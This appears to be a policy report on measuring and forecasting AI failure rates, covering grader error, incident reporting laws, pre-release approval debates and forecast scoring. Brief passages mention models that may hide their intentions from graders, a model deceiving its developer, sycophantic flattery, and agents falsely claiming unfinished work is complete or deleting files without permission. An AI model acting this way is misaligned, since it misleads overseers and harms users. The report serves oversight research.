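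These false alarms can also hide real changes. If the developer halves the true rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the grader's figure falls only from 110 to 105.

Grading errors can also make a bad forecast look good, for example when the simulated responses contain twice as many real failures as the model later produces in use and the developer uses the same grader for both.

| Per 100,000 responses | Simulation before release | Real use |
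|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 20 | 10 |
| Good responses wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Failures the grader reports | 120 | 110 |

The forecast was too high by a factor of two, but it appears to be off by only 9%.

OpenAI's graders must be better than this for the rarest failures. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. But most of those flags could be mistakes, and the false-alarm rate could be higher for more common failures. The published rates count what the graders flagged, without correcting for known error rates.

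The detector that mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests performs a different task from failure graders, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. But a grader that wrongly flagged acceptable responses at the same rate would flag about 5,400 of every 100,000.

### Correcting the rate by hand

The simplest correction is to have people check a random sample of the flagged responses. Suppose the grader flags 1,100 of a million responses, or 110 per 100,000, and reviewers confirm 18 of the 200 they check. About 9% of the flags are then real, so the corrected rate is about 10 failures per 100,000 responses. Because reviewers checked only 200, the 95% interval is about 6 to 15, but that is still more useful than the uncorrected 110.

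A developer could instead estimate how often the grader wrongly flags good responses and subtract those false alarms from the total flagged. This is riskier when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 and the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a developer who estimates the false-alarm rate at 0.09% would get a corrected failure rate of about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate.

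Checking flagged responses can't reveal failures that the grader missed. If 10 in every 100,000 responses are failures and the grader catches 8 of them, reviewers will confirm those 8 and have no sign of the other 2. Reviewers can look for missed failures by reading a random sample of unflagged responses, but the sample has to be enormous. If they read 1,000 and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on missed failures is still about 300 per 100,000, far above the actual 2.

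A cheaper method is to test the grader on responses that people already know are failures. If it catches 80 of 100, the developer can divide the confirmed rate of 8 by 0.8 to estimate a true rate of 10. However, typical failures are hard to find. Failures found by an earlier run of the same grader are ones it can recognise, so using them makes the grader look more sensitive than it is.

Reviewers also make mistakes. The doctors who rated visits to Penda's clinics often disagreed, and judging whether a chatbot has encouraged an unhealthy attachment may be no easier. Having two people review each response at least shows how often they disagree.

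### What developers can't see

A developer's measured rate applies only to the conversations it samples. OpenAI's sample, for example, left out business accounts and people who had opted out of data sharing. Suppose a developer can sample only 60% of a model's responses, and those fail at a rate of 10 per 100,000 while the other 40% fail at 40 per 100,000. The overall rate is 22 per 100,000, but the developer will measure 10, even if it takes a larger sample from the same 60%.

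When a company releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The company has no record of those conversations unless someone shares them. It can't calculate the failure rate because it doesn't know how many responses the model gave or how many of them were failures.

Some failures are hard to detect even when the developer can read the conversation. Williams and colleagues' graders judged one response at a time, but a user's growing dependence on a chatbot may show only over weeks. Williams and colleagues also warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to follow, or that the models may learn to hide their intentions. Either would make dishonesty harder for a grader to detect.

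A developer also rarely learns what happened after a conversation ended. A user who follows bad tax advice may not be fined until the following year, and someone who gets dangerous medical advice may ignore it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers judged that a language model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). The recommendation ended up in the final notes in only 67 visits (4.6%). Neither figure is the share of patients harmed, which would be even harder to measure.

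### Public databases of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm from all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find incidents in the news.

These collections are useful for learning what can go wrong. A developer can look up how earlier chatbots failed and write tests for the same problems, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. This helps developers predict which failures will occur, which is the least demanding kind of forecast.

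Databases of AI incidents compiled from press reports can't provide failure rates, for much the same reasons as MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports. Journalists cover failures that are new, funny or tragic, so they seldom report another case of a familiar failure, such as an invented citation. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. By OpenAI's figures, the number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024. Most of the incidents didn't involve ChatGPT, so dividing incidents by ChatGPT users wouldn't give a meaningful rate. But AI use clearly grew fast enough, and press interest in AI changed enough, that the rise in incidents doesn't show whether the failure rate rose or fell.

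### What the law requires developers to report

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report some incidents directly.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2, 2025 |
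| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other incidents | Originally from August 2, 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. It postpones the main rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In practice, this also postpones the reporting duty for these systems, which depends on those rules. A separate reporting duty covers only the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

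These laws concern serious harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report events such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to someone's health or property. But neither law would normally require a report about ChatGPT's flattery or the stray characters in Claude's answers. The reports may reveal dangerous events that would otherwise have stayed secret, but they can't be used to check forecasts of ordinary failures.

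None of these laws requires an incident report to include how much people used the system. SB 53, for example, requires the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If California received four reports one year and eight the next, officials could not tell from the reports whether the models had become more dangerous or people had just used them more.

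The EU already asks for this information about medical devices. Its Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to regularly report their sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. A company that runs its own language model could provide better figures because its servers handle every request.

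## What should pre-release testing of frontier models be required to show?

California, New York and the EU have decided what developers must report after something goes seriously wrong. People agree much less about what a developer should have to show before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Some want a regulator to approve each model, as the FDA approves high-risk devices. Others want developers to publish forecasts and be publicly scored on their accuracy. Many critics of approval would rather rely on gradual release, monitoring and quick repairs. Some people doubt that tests can establish safety against the gravest harms, so they want developers to offer other arguments for safety or delay release.

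### Approval before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, makes the fullest case for regulatory approval. It covers foundation models, the general models on which companies build chatbots and other products. It describes them as at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of devices, and more novel. Under its proposal, a developer would have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before selling it. Outside auditors would check the evidence, and industry fees would help pay for the regulator. High-risk uses would need a second approval. If harm appeared after release, the regulator could make the developer restrict or withdraw the model.

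The idea has had supporters in both US parties. A 2023 proposal published by Sen. Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have required a licence based partly on pre-release testing. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing some models only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

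*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why requiring a regulator's approval can improve testing. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would gather for itself, so the company runs more tests. The company also has a reason to be honest, because the same regulator will judge its next product.

Critics reply that delay can kill people too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA approved years after Europe did. That delay is estimated to have caused thousands of deaths a year. The essay also argues that large companies can afford the paperwork but startups can't, and that requiring approval for software that produces speech may be unconstitutional. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) expects mandatory vetting to add little security.

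Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) gives the best reply to these critics, which is that a voluntary system can't bind a developer who refuses to take part. This is a reason to make some rules mandatory, but not to copy the FDA's. The recall studies don't settle the matter either, since they couldn't show how many failures device approval prevents.

### How far the comparison with devices holds

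A medical device has a stated use, so a trial can test it on the kind of patient who will later receive it. Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell, for example, mention liver damage from drugs, which doctors have studied for decades and can measure. But nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so the AI Now Institute (2024) thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the models they are built on.

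A regulator could still require tests for a few specific harms. Just Security's article proposes starting with cybersecurity, because it is fairly easy to check whether a model has exploited a software flaw. This gives a clear threshold, but it measures only what the model can do. How often criminals succeed in using the model also depends on its refusals and the company's monitoring.

Frequent updates also make it hard to say when a changed model needs a new approval, because developers retrain models and customers adapt them or connect them to new tools. The beta-blocker essay notes that models often last only 10 to 15 months. A 30-day review would take up 7% to 10% of that life, and a 90-day review 20% to 30%. Repeating the review for every small change would take up far more. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to document foreseeable changes in their first risk assessment, which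 would let a regulator decide in advance which ones need new tests.

Copies of a model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use software with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have one. If every hospital runs the same model and the risk comes from one shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that none will have a failure and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases, so a forecast of the rate would not reveal the risk of every hospital failing at once. Identical copies also make testing and repair easier, because test results for one copy apply to all of them and a single repair can fix every copy the company runs.

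Some chatbot users try to make the model fail, which patients in a device trial don't usually do. A developer can hire people to attack the model before release, which is known as red-teaming. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests of banks, and warn that the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers can likewise test only the attacks they think of. Their results are more useful if the developer also reports how skilled the attackers were and how long they spent, since readers otherwise can't tell whether the model withstood an afternoon of attacks or six months of them.

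The biggest advantage of hosted models over medical devices is that they are easier to correct. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, while replacing an artificial hip takes surgery. This is a good reason to require less evidence about failures that are easy to notice and undo, but not about failures that could go unnoticed for months or do irreversible harm the first time they occur.

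It also doesn't help once a developer has released a model's weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host dangerous models to take them down, but people who have already downloaded a copy can keep using it and remove its safeguards. A developer planning to release weights should therefore have to test versions modified as a determined user might modify them, and meet a stricter standard than for a model it can switch off. Weights can also be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, whereas a thief could run a model that its developer had decided not to release.

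Carpenter and Ezell describe how even a strict regulator might not see all of a company's tests, might see them all but be misled, or might never learn that a model exists. The last problem may be the easiest to reduce, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the data centre's owner could report it. Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this proves approval impossible, and that better tests and institutions could make it more workable.

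### Testing the developer's predictions

Whoever decides on release needs to know whether a developer understands its own model. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes testing this directly with a "prediction evaluation". In Chan's main example, a developer has applied for a licence to release a model:

1. The developer gives the regulator the model and its own test results.
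2. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs.
3. The developer reads a description of the new tests in a monitored room, where it can't run them.
4. It predicts whether the model will succeed at each one and hands over its answers.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the predictions are poor, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release until the developer predicts better.

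Someone has to decide what counts as poor accuracy. Chan suggests that accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions is a bad sign, but this works only if about half the correct answers are yes. If the model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, a developer who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. A better test, which Chan also suggests, is to compare the developer with independent forecasters who know only basic facts such as the model's size.

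Chan also raises two objections to the idea. The first is that it may be simpler to run more tests. The reply is that extra tests cover only the extra cases, while a developer who keeps predicting new results correctly has probably learned something about cases nobody has tried. The second objection is that if nobody can predict a model's behaviour, the scores won't distinguish one developer from another. That can be settled only by trying the idea, and Chan suggests that developers start with experiments on themselves.

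A prediction evaluation is also limited because it compares predictions with more tests rather than with real use. OpenAI compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real use, but it chose the failures, ran the grader and replaced its forecasts after release. A regulator could combine the two approaches by choosing some of the failure categories itself, taking a dated copy of the forecasts before release and having an outsider score them later.

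### An example of a forecast table

The table shows what a developer might file for a model due out on March 1, 2027. All the figures are invented. They are failures per 100,000 responses, except in the last row, where they are per 100,000 coding tasks.

| Failure | Old model's rate | Forecast | 90% range | Date of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a citation | 200 | 120 | 45–320 | May 1, 2027 |
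| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 260 | 280 | 100–750 | May 1, 2027 |
| Giving harmful advice about self-harm | 4 | 3 | 1–8 | May 1, 2027 |
| Deleting files without permission | 12 | 20 | 5–80 | May 1 and August 1, 2027 |

The developer would also have to set the grading instructions, the sample size and the weeks the sample covers in advance. Otherwise it could choose whichever measurement best matched the forecast. Including the old model's rates lets readers check whether the forecast was more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not clearly more accurate than that assumption.

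The ranges are wide because forecasts are still inaccurate. OpenAI's had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With that median error, a 90% range must extend by a factor of about 2.7 in each direction if errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The first three rows use that factor, and the last uses 4 because people may give a new coding agent different work. The range for invented citations includes the old rate of 200, so the developer can't promise an improvement. These ranges may still be too narrow, since OpenAI's worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

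About one in ten actual failure rates should fall outside a forecast's 90% range, so a developer with 20 forecasts should expect about two misses. If the errors were independent, six or more misses would happen by chance only about 1% of the time and would suggest that the developer was overconfident.

### How a developer might game the score

The easiest trick is to give ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. Statisticians have a scoring rule that discourages this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 90% range from L to U, measured in doublings:

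score = log₂(U/L) + 20 × (doublings by which the real rate falls outside the range)

Lower scores are better. A range from 50 to 200 spans two doublings, so it scores 2 if the real rate is inside it and 22 if the real rate is 400. A range from 1 to 1,000 scores about 10 even when it is right. If the narrower range is right 90% of the time and otherwise misses by one doubling, it averages 4, so the developer does better by giving the narrower range. The developer gets its best expected score by stating the range it believes in.

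A regulator might want to penalise forecasts that are too low more heavily than ones that are too high, because a low forecast could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Chan points out that developers would then exaggerate their forecasts to be safe, and suggests assessing the reasoning behind each forecast and penalising developers who consistently predict too high. Another remedy is to score errors equally in both directions but base the release decision on the top of the forecast range. Exaggerating would then make approval less likely, while a forecast that was too low would earn a bad score and closer scrutiny of the developer's next model.

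A developer could also game the check by picking failures whose rates rarely change, replacing the model shortly beforehand, or changing its methods so much that nobody can make a fair comparison. A change of methods prevented a fair comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecasts, whether or not OpenAI intended it. Outsiders could guard against some of this by choosing part of the list of failures and requiring an early check whenever a developer retires a model. They would still need access to private conversations, or at least an auditor with that access.

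### Gradual release and quick repairs

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats. Under this approach, a company can release a new model to a few users first and widen access if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a service produces ten million responses a day and the new model writes 1% of them. A failure that affects 20 of every 100,000 responses will occur about 20 times on the first day, which is enough to notice but far fewer than the 2,000 times it would occur after a full release. But a failure that occurs once in 100 million responses would take about 1,000 days to appear at this stage, so gradual release does little to reveal very rare failures.

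The early users also need to resemble the later ones. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Trusted partners are presumably less likely than the public to attack a model, so a preview with little misuse is weak evidence about misuse after release. Developers also have to measure the relevant behavior, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

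A promise to monitor a model after release is worth little if nobody enforces it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. Developers also need to be able to stop a model that misbehaves. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Rep. Lieu and Rep. Moran, would require the largest developers to maintain that ability and to preserve records of what went wrong.

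### When tests can't settle the question

OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Missing a failure that rare may be tolerable if it is an invented citation, but even one case of useful help with a biological weapon could be unacceptable. OpenAI therefore says the method complements red-teaming and targeted tests of rare risks rather than replacing them.

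Some people conclude that developers should have to offer more than test results for the gravest harms. One option is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, together with its evidence. For example, a developer might remove a model's refusals and show that experts still can't get useful help with a weapon from it. How often the ordinary model refuses would then hardly matter. This replaces a question about a very rare event with one that a feasible test can address, but the argument fails once models can provide such help. The developer would then have to rely on safeguards and show that they don't all fail in the same situations. Carpenter and Ezell also mention studying a model's internal calculations, which could provide evidence that doesn't depend on how it behaves in a test.

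If no such argument is convincing, the remaining option is to wait. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, rather than asking for an immediate halt.

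One objection to waiting is that nobody can prove a catastrophe impossible, so the wait might never end. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators not to adopt the most restrictive policy just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome. People who want to wait can answer this by limiting the demand to a few extreme harms and stating in advance what evidence would be enough. A country that waits alone may also fall behind others, which is presumably why the signatories want an international effort.

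### What the rules require now

In early December 2026, no US federal law required approval of a frontier model before release. President Trump's June order calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order also created a voluntary review of up to 30 days and expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

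In practice the government has gone further. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the public. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches a similar conclusion. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the informal version may be worse, because there is no public standard for what makes a model safe and companies have no clear way to appeal.

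Three bills in Congress would create formal powers to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test or verify | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development |
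| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, longer than many models last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. The negotiators disagree about who should run the tests.

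States have mostly required disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require developers to predict their models' failure rates. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors can check whether a developer followed its own framework, but they can check the accuracy of its forecasts only if it has made some.

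The EU comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess serious risks. Companies can sign the accompanying code of practice to show that they comply, and the code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm. But these estimates can be qualitative, so a developer can answer "low" instead of giving a number that others could check later.

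Developers' own frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous abilities. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards once a model could give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. That requirement depends on what the model can do, not on a forecast of how often it will fail. OpenAI publishes such forecasts voluntarily, separately from the framework.

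Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies did not promise to publish predicted failure rates or compare them with the rates observed after release.
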